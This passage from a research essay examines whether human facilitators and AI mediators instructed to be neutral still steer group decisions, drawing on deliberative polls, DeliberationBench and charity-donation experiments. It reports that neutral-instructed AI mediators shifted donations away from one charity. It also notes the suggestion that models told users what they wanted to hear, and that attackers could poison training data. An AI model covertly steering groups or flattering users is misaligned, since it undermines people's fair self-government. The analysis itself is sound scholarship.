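Every policy on the list had arguments on both sides, and politicians from rival parties would probably check for that. But a participant who cared mainly about human rights, or about preserving local customs, would have found little to use in the arguments for or against. The moderators had to make sure the groups discussed the briefing's arguments, so its omissions could carry over into the conversation. Anicker adds that an expert briefing shows readers which positions are respectable, and that the range of these positions is almost always narrower than the range of opinion in the population.

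Anicker showed that the briefing was slanted, but not that it steered the participants, because he analysed the document and did not measure whether it changed anyone's mind. A defender of deliberative polls could also blame the execution, since a reviewer who worked on refugee law might have caught the problem. Anicker answers that some narrowing is unavoidable, because no 14-page text can cover migration as a legal, cultural, religious, economic and humanitarian question. At least anyone can count the arguments in a written briefing, as he did, whereas few people can check what a moderator said in a closed room.

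The ban on judging arguments may itself discourage argument. Because moderators decide who speaks next, participants tend to address them instead of each other. Moderators also have to respond to each claim without agreeing or disagreeing, which is easiest to do by acknowledging it as the speaker's sincere view. Anicker suspects that whole groups adopt this habit and stop arguing. He cites a study by André Bächtiger and Marlène Gerber of four EuroPolis groups, chosen because their members disagreed widely. Participation was fairly equal, but sustained arguments were almost absent, and most contributions neither agreed nor disagreed with the one before.

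All four groups had moderators, so the study cannot show that moderation was the cause. But if Anicker is right, a rule that applies to everyone and mentions no policy still protects claims that would not have survived a challenge, which helps whichever side makes more such claims.

### Automating the moderator

Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls uses software as the moderator. Participants meet by video and join a queue to speak. The software limits the length of each turn, prompts people who have said little, and takes the group through a timed agenda. Its designers, Lodewijk Gelauff and colleagues, call the platform self-moderating. The role suits automation because, as Tessler and colleagues observe, mediation in a deliberative poll mostly involves managing the conversation and giving everyone a chance to speak.

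A timer can't encourage one side through its tone of voice, and organisers can publish its settings and use the same ones in thousands of groups. But identical settings can still affect people differently. If the town committee adopted one-minute turns in its text chat, a fast typist might manage 50 words and the fifth member only 15. Giving everyone 50 words instead would be just as equal and would let the fifth member finish, but the others would have to wait more than three minutes. A human moderator would probably make an exception for the slow typist, which would be considerate but would bring back the personal discretion that the software was supposed to remove.

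### Fairness inside an AI mediator

Drafting a group statement requires much more judgement than running a queue. Tessler and colleagues discuss how to do it fairly, using the Habermas Machine as their main example. They compare its three stages to an election. Drafting the statements is like nominating candidates, predicting each member's ranking is like voting, and combining the rankings is like counting the votes.

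Fair drafting means that the candidate statements together reflect the spread of opinion in the group. If the machine writes 30 drafts for the town committee, about 12 should lean towards roads, 12 towards the library and 6 towards the three-way split. The original machine avoided repeating drafts but had no mechanism for matching this spread. Tessler and colleagues suggest comparing the drafts with the members' opinions, using numerical representations of the texts' meaning. They admit that the measure is imperfect, because a good compromise may not closely resemble any of the opinions that went into it.

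Fair prediction means the machine is equally accurate about everyone. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Suppose that in a committee of five, two members prefer one draft and two prefer another. The machine predicts all four correctly but is right about the fifth member only 60% of the time. It will choose the wrong draft in 40% of such committees. If the model also tends to fill gaps in its knowledge with the most common opinion in its training data, these errors will steer committees towards that opinion.

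As remedies, Tessler and colleagues propose that the machine account for its uncertainty about each member, ask that person a clarifying question, or display its predictions so that members can correct them. A model trained on people's actual rankings may also do better than a more powerful general one. In the original experiments, a small, dated model trained this way outperformed a large, state-of-the-art chatbot model at this task.

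The last stage, combining the rankings, requires a choice of values that greater accuracy can't settle. Suppose five members would score draft A at 9, 8, 8, 8 and 1 out of 10, and all would give draft B a 6. A designer who adds up the scores will choose A, 34 to 30, while one who considers only the least satisfied member will choose B, 6 to 1. Researchers tested a predecessor of the Habermas Machine with rules ranging from one of these extremes to the other.

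Scores also reward exaggeration. If the fifth member falsely rates A at 0 and B at 10, B wins by 34 to 33. This would not work in the Habermas Machine, which compares only rankings, because A would still beat B by four members to one. Tessler and colleagues see the explicit counting rule as an advantage, since an organiser can inspect and replace it. A chatbot simply told to write a fair statement also has to weigh members against each other, but without a rule that anyone can inspect.

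For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could read the statement from every layer, which would make errors easier to find than in a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But the seating plan could affect the outcome. If a simple majority decided each layer, 216 residents could decide for the whole town, provided six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Random seating makes that pattern extremely unlikely, and the machine looks for common ground rather than bare majorities, but the example shows that a procedure can be fair at every table and still be unfair to the town.

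Tessler and colleagues do not expect fair design to be enough. They call for continued monitoring and for people who can intervene, because prediction errors could bias the statements in ways that are hard to notice.

### Approximating neutrality

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) doubt that any AI system can be politically neutral. They argue that the political centre is a position like any other, that doing nothing favours the stronger side, and that the ideal of neutrality already assumes values such as tolerance. They add that, in practice, models learn from biased data and biased human ratings, and that a model that is neutral on average may still slant a particular answer.

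These arguments are strongest against neutrality of effect, which defenders of fair procedure have already given up. Patten could accept that neutrality depends on tolerance, given the values on which he bases his own version. Fisher and colleagues allow that people who accept such values may be able to justify political principles neutrally. Their disagreement with the proceduralists is therefore smaller than their title suggests.

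Their practical advice starts from a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to approximate it, at three levels:

- In a single answer, a model can refuse, offer related facts without answering directly, present all the reasonable viewpoints, or answer and disclose its bias.
- Across all its answers, a system can respond in the same way whoever is asking, mirror each user's own outlook, or come with a published account of its biases.
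- Across the market, people can choose among many systems with different biases.

Some of these approaches suit one person with a chatbot better than a group. A summary shared by five committee members cannot mirror each member's outlook. If the mediator refuses to summarise a heated topic, the talkative members will keep dominating the discussion. Disclosure helps people choose a system, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models can influence political decisions even when users know about the bias.

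Responding the same way no matter who is asking comes closest to procedural neutrality, and a council could test whether a mediator does this. The council could swap the names of the roads supporters and the library supporters in a transcript, leave their arguments unchanged, and see whether the mediator's summary gives either argument more space than before.

Presenting all the reasonable viewpoints is harder to check, because somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues tested models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to questions about political opinions, and DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o also did the labelling, and a human check of a small sample found 75% agreement. Such a test can detect a model that takes sides, but the EuroPolis briefing would probably have passed it, because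 the briefing gave both sides of every policy while leaving out most of the non-economic reasons.

### When a fair rule keeps helping the same side

According to Lowry's *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (2011), most prominent defenders of neutrality mean that a policy's justification should be neutral. But Lowry also discusses Michael Pendlebury's argument that justifications and effects are hard to separate. If a policy disadvantages a group, its members can reasonably find the case for the policy less convincing. A facilitator's rule may therefore look fair when a council adopts it but need a better defence once results from a thousand committees show who loses by it.

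Two of the imagined mediator's rules, giving equal time and restating exact sums, have this problem, because both lead to more money for youth clubs. The council can tell a roads supporter who lost under equal time that the committee heard relevant facts it would otherwise have missed. If the supporter lost because the mediator repeated "£25,000", the council can say only that the software repeats everyone's figures. Anyone who finds the first answer satisfactory and the second weak is judging the rules partly by how they change people's minds.

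## The case for judging influence by its quality

When the council tells the roads supporter that equal time brought out relevant facts, it defends the rule by pointing to why people changed their minds. The third position is that any facilitator's influence should be judged this way. A facilitator that never changed anyone's mind would be of little use, so its defenders should show that members changed their minds for reasons those members would endorse.

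Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, discusses an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with AI models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift may be legitimate if people heard better arguments, but not if the models left out important facts, so Stray does not treat it as proof of bias. Banning all persuasion would not help, because models would then have to withhold good arguments.

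A before-and-after survey shows that people changed their minds but not why. Supporters of this position therefore rely on indirect tests. They compare the change with one produced by a trusted process, ask opposing sides whether a text is fair, or check that the group knows about the influence and can stop it.

### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls as their trusted process. If talking to an AI model about a policy moves opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll on that policy did, they count this as some evidence that the influence is benign. People who disagree about the policy can accept this test if they agree that deliberative polls change minds in an acceptable way.

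Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-six concerned how chatbots should behave and came from a forum run with Meta. The other 29 concerned taxes, benefits, voting, and climate and energy. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They gave the models in the policy discussions only one instruction, which was not to reveal their name or maker. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

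Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after discussion. In the policy discussions, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who moved opposite ways and people who just answered a little differently the second time.

For the comparison with the polls, the researchers used the net change on each proposal, in which opposite movements cancel. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more after the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). It was not significant among the quarter of participants who talked about travel instead (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so merely chatting with a machine does not explain the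 association.

A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real association, one at least this strong would appear about 2% of the time. It does not measure how strong the association is, and the paper shows the correlations only in its charts. Hewitt and colleagues note that random error in both sets of data probably makes the association look weaker than it is.

The polls brought the average Democrat and the average Republican 0.31 points closer together, while the conversations left the gap almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this. An AI mediator with the same tendency might behave differently in a group, where it cannot easily agree with everyone.

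The six models had similar effects on opinion. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this encouraging, but it also means that a council that objects to one model's influence might change little by switching to another.

### What the benchmark inherits

Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark assumes people in deliberative polls change their minds mainly because of information, reflection and discussion. If a poll steered its participants, a model that steers people the same way will pass.

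*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy in which 962 people deliberated in 104 online groups. Their opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Compared with no deliberation, this shift looks like steering, though perhaps of a good kind. The organisers provided balanced briefings and expert panels and did not set out to persuade anyone, and better-informed people may well want more action.

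But the organisers cared about the subject. In Stanford FSI's *Together For Our Planet* (2021), Larry Diamond, one of the researchers, calls climate change the most important issue facing humanity and hopes to identify policies that would help the United States lead the move away from fossil fuels. The briefing may still have been balanced, but the shift in opinion cannot show that it was. Twelve of the benchmark's 29 political proposals came from this poll, and a model that favoured climate action would tend to agree with the poll's results on those twelve, whatever arguments the model used.

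The chatbot proposals raise a similar worry. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) designed that forum with Meta, which makes chatbots and developed one of the six models in the experiment. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, but if the briefing and the models both described chatbots too favourably, their agreement would still count as a success.

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines how people in such polls change their minds. It compares 1,529 participants in the Meta forum, from four countries, with 1,094 people who only answered the surveys. The study looked at whether people changed places in the ranking from least to most supportive, which would have stayed the same if everyone had moved up by one point. On 41 of 44 questions, the ranking changed more among those who deliberated, which suggests that individuals reconsidered their views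 rather than merely shifting together.

In a different poll, held with American colleges, Goyal and colleagues compared opinion changes with the transcripts of 116 groups. They used a language model to score each statement as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal. A one-point rise in a group's average score was associated with a rise of 1.6 points in its members' support, on a scale from 0 to 10. Even among members who had said nothing about the proposal, support rose by about 1.2 points. The relationship was stronger where speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but the researchers found no such effect where speakers offered new ideas.

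These results only partly support the benchmark's assumption. People responded more to claims that came with some justification, but an anecdote can mislead, and members may have gone along with the group's mood. The study also could not establish cause, because people whom the briefing had already convinced would also have spoken in favour.

Kroner Dale and colleagues advise developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark, because a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments, or move them the other way by mentioning a fact that the briefing omitted. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a reason to investigate, which is more defensible than using the benchmark to certify models as safe. Even so, the benchmark will not detect any steering that the models share with the polls.

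### Maximum equal approval

Stray's own test, which he calls maximum equal approval, doesn't need an earlier poll. He proposes that an AI model answer a controversial question with the text that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with both sides approving at the same rate. Survey respondents judge whether the text fairly represents their view among others, not whether they would have chosen it.

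Suppose a mediator drafts two summaries of the dispute over roads and the library, and the council surveys 100 supporters of each.

| | Roads supporters who approve | Library supporters who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 70% | 40% |
| Draft B | 55% | 55% |

Each draft has 110 approvals, so a simple count is a tie, but B wins under Stray's rule. B would still win if the town had 150 roads supporters and 50 library supporters, even though A would then have 125 approvals to B's 110. A draft that 45% of each side approved would be as balanced as B but would lose to it, because more people on each side approve of B.

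*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. The rule first discards any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. It then chooses the remaining answer with the smallest gap, |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, where s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of answer y. This can equalize approval mainly by lowering it on one side. If a new draft had the approval of 70% of roads supporters and 54% of library supporters, B would still win, although its approval would be 15 points lower among roads supporters and only one point higher among library supporters.

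Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion and gun control, with 7,434 participants. Participants rated the ordinary answers of five models and answers that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote for one side or for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two-sided answers averaged 0.68 among people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. One-sided answers scored about 0.75 among people on the side they favored and below 0.5 among opponents. Most people therefore approved only slightly less of an answer when it included the other side as well, though on abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers leaned liberal, scoring 0.60 among conservatives and 0.72 among liberals.

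This is good news for anyone who wants a mediator's summaries to be acceptable to both sides. But the study measured approval, not whether the answers changed anyone's opinion, and one doesn't always predict the other. In DeliberationBench, participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most qualities, yet it changed opinions in much the same way as they did.

Stray accepts that an answer both sides approve of equally may still persuade people, and expects each side to object if the other side's arguments are misleading. But people can object only to what they notice, and the politicians who reviewed the EuroPolis briefing did not remove its economic slant.

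A side can also gain by withholding approval. Suppose a third draft, C, has the approval of 45% of roads supporters and 65% of library supporters. B should win, but 15 of the 100 library supporters withhold approval they would otherwise have given to each draft. B's figures become 55% and 40%, and C's become 45% and 50%. C now has the smallest gap, so the library side gets the draft it prefers. The same could happen without anyone acting strategically if one side trusted AI less. The nearly equal scores for two-sided answers suggest that this was not a large problem in the study, but its participants had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

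### Who counts as a side

The rule also requires somebody to decide which sides exist, and that decision can change which draft wins. Suppose only 10% of youth club supporters approve of draft B, because it never mentions the club. Another draft mentions the club, and 50% of roads supporters, 50% of library supporters and 45% of club supporters approve of it. B wins with 55% against 50% if the council recognises only the roads and library sides, but the other draft wins if the council also counts club supporters as a side, because its approval rates are much closer together.

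Stray considers this perhaps the hardest part of his proposal. He suggests including positions that many people hold or that affect many people, but thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. He also warns that an attacker could make a fringe position look popular by planting material in a model's training data. The attacker could gain a lot from this, because every recognised side counts equally.

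Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides with a clustering method that divides a population of n people into k positions and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. If k is three, a group in the committee of five needs at least 5/3 members, which means two people. The roads and library pairs qualify, but the fifth member does not. If k is five, one person is enough. The method makes the choice of sides more systematic, but somebody still has to choose k.

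Equal approval may also be the wrong aim where one side has much more power. Stray and colleagues acknowledge a criticism they associate with the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating unequal groups identically preserves the inequality. They reply that their rule gives small groups more weight than their numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one. The extra weight helps a minority only if somebody has recognised it as a side.

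### Consent and publicity

Another approach lets the group judge the influence for itself, under two conditions. Publicity requires that members know how the facilitator influences them, and consent requires that they have agreed to this influence and can change it. A committee may therefore ask its mediator to argue against whichever plan is ahead, much as a person on a diet may ask a friend to hide the biscuits. The council's signed reminder about the cost of late road repairs meets the publicity condition, but it meets the consent condition only if the committee has agreed to it and can switch it off. Summaries tilted in return for a paving contractor's secret payment meet neither condition.

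Stanford's online platform already gives groups some control of this kind by prompting members to decide whether they have discussed a proposal enough. This takes a power away from the facilitator. But if a majority is enough to move on, the group can consent without every member consenting, and four members of the town committee could end the discussion while the fifth is still typing. Requiring everyone's agreement would protect the fifth member but would let any one person prolong the meeting.

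Openness does not make every kind of influence acceptable either. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that a system could be entirely open about how it works and still manipulate people. For example, a mediator might announce that it will message undecided members every minute until they agree. Members could see what it was doing and still give in. Consent offers more protection than openness in this case, provided that members can stop the messages once they have had enough.

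It is also unclear how much people's trust depends on knowing the rules. Stray's research proposal *Politically Neutral AI* (2025) included a plan to show people answers with and without a description of the neutrality rule, to test whether they found the procedure legitimate. The 2026 study did not make this comparison, and its participants did not know how the researchers had prompted the models.

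The most serious difficulty is that members can consent to a rule without knowing its effect. A committee would probably accept a mediator that restates exact sums, unaware that doing so favours youth clubs. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) recommends giving users ways to challenge what an AI system produces, but a member who reads a single accurate summary has nothing to challenge.

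The committee could consent to this kind of steering only if the supplier or an independent tester measured it and told the members the result. A useful notice might read, "In 1,000 committees, this setting raised the youth club's average share by £3,000 compared with having no mediator." The members could then keep the setting or turn it off. They would also know the baseline, and could ask for a different comparison if their real alternative was a human chair.

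## Do human facilitators change what groups decide?

Human chairs also affect what groups decide, so a council that dislikes an AI mediator's influence on its committees would not escape influence by going back to them. In some experiments, moderators argued for one of the options, while in others the researchers varied only who ran the meeting or what rules it followed. Experiments with partisan moderators show how much a chair can influence a group, but they are weak evidence about chairs who keep their opinions to themselves, as most facilitators promise to do.

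### Moderators who take a side

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, tested partisan moderators in an introductory politics course at Yale University. The 107 students decided by majority vote whether to write three short papers or one short and one long, and whether to take a single cumulative exam or a midterm and a narrower final. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each question for 15 minutes and then voted by secret ballot. The results were binding on the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

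A graduate student moderated each group. In some groups, chosen at random, the moderator read neutral announcements. In the others, the moderator read three short statements in favour of one option, and nodded or shook their head as the students spoke. One statement in favour of the long paper, for example, was that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of an assignment and a long paper needs only one idea. The moderators had no power over the students' grades. Those who had to favour an option complained that the script left them "paralyzed".

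Even so, moderators who argued for an option moved votes. The long paper won 17% of the votes in groups with a neutral moderator and 37.5% where the moderator argued for it. On the exam, 94% of students with a neutral moderator voted for the midterm option, compared with 74% where the moderator argued for the cumulative exam. When moderators backed the option that was already popular, the effect was weaker or statistically insignificant, because few students were left to persuade. Neither result for the class changed because both majorities were large, but a shift of 20 points would have decided a close vote.

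The significance tests treat the 107 students as independent, but they were in 24 groups whose members heard the same discussion and influenced one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the tests suggest. The experiment also could not separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from the effect of the moderator's arguments. That distinction matters if influence is judged by its quality, because a student who realised that one long paper needs fewer ideas had a reason to switch that a student who copied the moderator lacked.

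Spada and Vreeland suspect that real moderators often have more influence than the moderators in their study did. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help set the city's budget, Spada watched moderators interrupt people, shout, and warn that anyone who criticised the city government would get no money for their projects.

### Rules that take no side

The Yale experiment also tested something closer to ordinary facilitation. The researchers gave some groups, again chosen at random, a strict rule for taking turns. Everyone had to get a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, and the moderator cut off people who went over their time. The other groups talked as they liked.

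In the discussion about papers, the strict rule raised the vote for the long paper by 17 percentage points, whatever the moderator said. Moderators who argued for the long paper raised it by about 21 points in the same analysis, so a rule that mentioned neither option had nearly as large an effect as a moderator who openly favoured one. Only 15% of students had preferred the long paper beforehand, and the rule may have worked by ensuring that they got to explain why.

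In the discussion about exams, the rule again moved votes away from the majority's choice, but only by 8 points, which could easily be chance. Spada and Vreeland suggest that too few students held the minority view for the rule to help them. Each group also kept the rule it had used for the first discussion, so the second discussion was not an independent test.

If the first result is real, turn-taking rules favour whichever option starts out behind. A mediator that closes every discussion early would have the opposite effect. An average across all towns could hide either effect.

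Other studies of moderators who gave no opinions have had mixed results. Spada and Vreeland cite an experiment by John Fulwider, who randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a moderator and found that people were more likely to change their minds with one. This shows that moderators influenced people but not that they steered them, since the changes could have gone either way. Spada and Vreeland also cite Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, who compared active moderators with passive ones and found no robust difference in their groups' policy views. This is some of the best evidence that a moderator's style matters little, but it cannot show the effect of having a moderator, because all of Farrar's groups had one.

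### How much depends on who is in the chair

Researchers can also let facilitators work in their own way and compare the outcomes of their meetings. Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu did this during a nationwide deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe. They randomly assigned discussion leaders to meetings, and some leaders ran more than one. The leader's identity accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes.

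Humphreys later worked on a similar study in Uganda. *Three Facets of Political Inequality* (Bosancianu, Garcia-Hernandez and Humphreys, 2020) analysed 188 meetings in Kampala, where the city authority wanted residents' advice on a charter of its duties to them. Of the 25 facilitators, 15 were city officials. The other ten were experienced survey staff from an outside organisation, whom the researchers trained to guide the discussion without bringing in their own opinions. Villages were randomly assigned to one type of facilitator or the other.

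The researchers measured the facilitators' influence with R², the share of the variation in decisions explained by who facilitated. With 25 facilitators and 188 meetings, R² would be about 0.13 by chance even if facilitators made no difference. The adjusted figures correct for this.

| Question | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|
| How should the authority communicate with residents? | 0.35 |
| Should spending favour growth or equality? | 0.14 |
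| Should fees and taxes rise to pay for more services? | 0.13 |
| Is the authority going in the right direction? | 0.12 |
| How local should budget reports be? | 0.09 |
| Who should monitor the charter? | −0.04 |

The negative figure means that facilitators accounted for slightly less of the variation than would be expected by chance. In an update with the same title, Bosancianu, Humphreys and Garcia-Hernandez (2023) put the facilitators' share between 10% and 25%.

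It is tempting to read an R² of 0.13 as meaning that facilitators decided 13% of the meetings. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu warn that the figure is only "a lower bound on the frequency with which leaders can directly alter outcomes". A simple model shows why. Suppose there are two options, half of the facilitators always want one and half always want the other. Each facilitator imposes their choice in a share p of their meetings, and the remaining meetings are as unpredictable as a coin toss. Then:

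- A facilitator who wants option A gets it in p + (1 − p)/2 of their meetings, which equals (1 + p)/2.
- A facilitator who wants option B ends up with A in (1 − p)/2 of theirs.
- Each facilitator's average is therefore p/2 away from the overall average of one half, so the variance between facilitators is p²/4.
- The total variance of a fifty-fifty outcome is 1/4, so R² = p².

In this model, facilitators who impose their choice in half of their meetings produce an R² of only 0.25. An R² of 0.13 corresponds to imposing it in 36% of meetings, and an R² of 0.35 to 59%. Real facilitators are less single-minded, and each R² is an estimate with some error, but in the model even a modest R² can reflect considerable influence.

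R² also measures only differences between facilitators. If every chair in a county imposed the roads plan on every committee, the chairs would all have the same record and R² would be zero. So although a high R² shows that it matters which facilitator a group gets, facilitators could all be steering groups in the same direction even when R² is low.

Another weakness of the Kampala figures is that the facilitators themselves reported what each group had decided. Two facilitators might have heard much the same discussion and written down different conclusions, so some of the measured influence may reflect differences in reporting rather than in what the residents thought. This makes little difference to the city authority, which receives only the record, but a resident might feel misreported rather than persuaded.

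### Do facilitators push towards their own views?

The 2020 paper on Kampala is inconsistent about whether facilitators' own views affected decisions. Its introduction describes the "views" of discussion leaders as strongly affecting the results, but it concludes that facilitators did not move decisions towards their own preferences. The conclusion fits the evidence better, since the R² analysis uses the facilitators' identities, not their opinions. In the update, Bosancianu and colleagues call it puzzling that neither the facilitators' preferences nor the participants' seem to explain what the meetings decided.

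They then used a machine-learning method to look for anything else that did. The facilitator's age was among the four most useful predictors for five of the six questions, though adding such predictors made the model only slightly more accurate. Age may partly reflect who employed the facilitator, because the officials were on average nine years older than the outside facilitators. It may also reflect unmeasured differences in manner or authority.

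The São Tomé study seemed to find the opposite, with opinions moving towards those of the leaders. But Humphreys and his co-authors recorded the leaders' preferences a week after the meetings, when the groups might already have influenced them. Spada and Vreeland consider this unlikely because it would require leaders to be both highly influential and highly malleable. But that combination is plausible, since a chair whose habits had led a group to a conclusion could easily come to like it. The Kampala researchers avoided the problem by asking facilitators for their preferences before the meetings, and they found no movement of opinion towards those preferences.

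The interests of a facilitator's employer might still affect a group's decisions even when the facilitator's private opinions do not. Bosancianu and colleagues compared meetings led by officials with meetings led by outsiders and found little or no difference on three of the five charter questions. On fees and taxes, however, the odds that a group would choose to raise rather than lower them were about four times as high when an official led the meeting. City staff favoured higher fees, but only a minority of residents did. Groups led by officials also leaned towards communication through social media, but that result was weaker, and the update reports a clear difference on only one of the five questions.

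Groups chaired by an official were also about 16 percentage points more likely to agree that the authority was going in the right direction, though the difference was only marginally significant. The researchers point out that this need not involve manipulation, since people may simply have told a city official what they thought the official wanted to hear. Facilitators who aim to be neutral and follow a neutral procedure can have this effect just because participants know who employs them, and more training in neutral behaviour would not remove it.

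The study found few other differences, but this is only mildly reassuring. *Representative outcomes through citizen consultative meetings*, a brief from the International Growth Centre, one of the study's funders, reports that residents and local officials had similar priorities to begin with. Where they agreed, an official could have pushed hard for the authority's view and the results would not have shown it. The officials' preferences on the charter also closely resembled those of the outside facilitators, so comparing the two groups could not have revealed a bias they shared.

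The facilitators may also have helped quieter residents. Men spoke for nearly two minutes longer than women on average, a large gap when a typical participant spoke for five to seven minutes. More educated people and native speakers of Luganda, the main local language, also spoke more. Yet none of these groups consistently got the decisions it had wanted beforehand. In the update, Bosancianu and colleagues suggest that facilitators offset the advantage of talkative residents, and they report some evidence that facilitators amplified the opinions of less powerful groups. That would be a substantial influence on the outcome, and many people would welcome it. But every meeting had a facilitator, so the study cannot show that talkative residents would otherwise have won.

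### Moderated groups that do not polarise

Research on deliberative polls is often more reassuring about moderated discussion. Researchers look for distortions that arise among the members. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define two of them. A group homogenises if its members' opinions become less varied, and it polarises if its average opinion moves towards the extreme it was already nearer. Group discussion tends to polarise people in psychology laboratories. An earlier study by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn found no such polarisation in deliberative polls, although participants did move towards the views of their own group.

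Moderators may be the reason that deliberative polls did not polarise. Spada and Vreeland suggest this because the laboratory groups, which did polarise, had no moderators. Many professional moderators have trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may discourage sharp disagreement without meaning to. If so, they steer groups away from extreme positions. This explanation is plausible but untested, and deliberative polls also differ from laboratory groups in other ways, such as their balanced briefings.

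A test for polarisation can also miss steering towards one option. Suppose opinions about road spending run from 0 (much less) to 1 (much more), and moderators nudge every group up by 0.1. A group that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.7, closer to the extreme it already leaned towards, so it polarises. A group that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.5, which counts as the opposite. With equal numbers of each kind of group, average polarisation is zero. If everyone in a group moves by the same amount, the spread of opinions within it doesn't change either. Neither a test for polarisation nor a test for spread would then detect the steering, although every group now wants to spend more on roads than it did before.

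*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, compares human and automated moderation in a Finnish citizens' parliament run as a deliberative poll. The 671 participants came from a random sample of the population, and the researchers randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation. Groups of about ten discussed proposals on drug policy and on the price and taxation of fuel. Everyone received the same briefing and rules and could ask experts questions.

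Their conference abstract gives predictions but no results. They expected opinions to become less polarised and, on average, more progressive, with the same changes under all three kinds of moderation. A finding of no difference would suggest that a human moderator's tone and judgement matter little when the rules are the same, which would support using software as a timekeeper. But with roughly 22 groups for each kind of moderation, the experiment could miss small differences. And if opinions became more progressive under all three, the comparison could not show whether this came from better information, a slant in the briefing, or rules that human and automated moderators both enforced.

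### Limiting a moderator's influence

Spada and Vreeland recommend several precautions, including that organisers warn participants that moderators may influence them, since people resist persuasion better when they know a speaker intends to persuade them. A warning is most useful against a moderator who openly argues for an option, and less useful against a turn-taking rule, which changes what the group hears without any attempt at persuasion.

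Organisers can also ask moderators about their preferences in advance and pair up those who disagree. This should work well where moderators push for what they want. In Kampala, facilitators made a difference but not in the direction of their stated preferences, so pairing them this way would not have addressed their influence.

Organisers can assign moderators at random without knowing why moderators influence decisions. If they draw from a varied pool, an interest group cannot easily target the moderators, whose different biases may offset one another over many meetings. But a lottery among 25 people who all favour roads, or 25 copies of the same AI mediator, would not offset their shared bias.

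## Do AI mediators told to be neutral change what groups decide?

Researchers can give copies of one AI mediator to hundreds of groups and check whether the groups' decisions move in the same direction. Parisi and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind, the charity experiment in which one cause lost money under two mediators that were both told to be neutral.

### The same agreement, different donations

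The main study, completed in November 2025, had 675 participants in 225 groups of three. Each group completed three rounds in random order, one without a mediator, one with the summarising mediator and one with the principles-based mediator. In each round, the members saw three of nine charities, privately divided a budget among them, discussed the division by text chat for five minutes, and then privately divided the budget again. The researchers made real donations based on the final divisions, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

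Both mediators ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their instructions began by calling the model "a neutral facilitator" and barred it from introducing its own ideas. The principles-based mediator was to speak only when it detected one of six problems, such as a silent member or an agreement nobody had given a reason for.

On a 100-point scale, agreement rose by 29 points in discussions without a mediator, 32 points with the summarising mediator and 26 points with the principles-based one. These differences were not significant. The mediators had little room to increase agreement, because members finished with identical divisions in at least half of the discussions without a mediator.

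The mediators made no apparent difference to how much groups agreed, but the Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points with the principles-based mediator and by 3.8 with the summarising one. These shifts cost the charity only about $65 of the $6,281 that the study paid out, ignoring the extra weight for groups that agreed. This was partly because each charity appeared in only one of a group's three rounds, and a third of all rounds had no mediator. The same proportion of a city's grant budget would be enough money to matter.

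### How firm the finding is

Parisi and colleagues chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, so their analysis of each charity's share was only exploratory. The p-values for the two falls in share are below 0.001, which is low enough to remain significant after correcting for the 18 comparisons across charities and mediators, but only if the test treated the data correctly.

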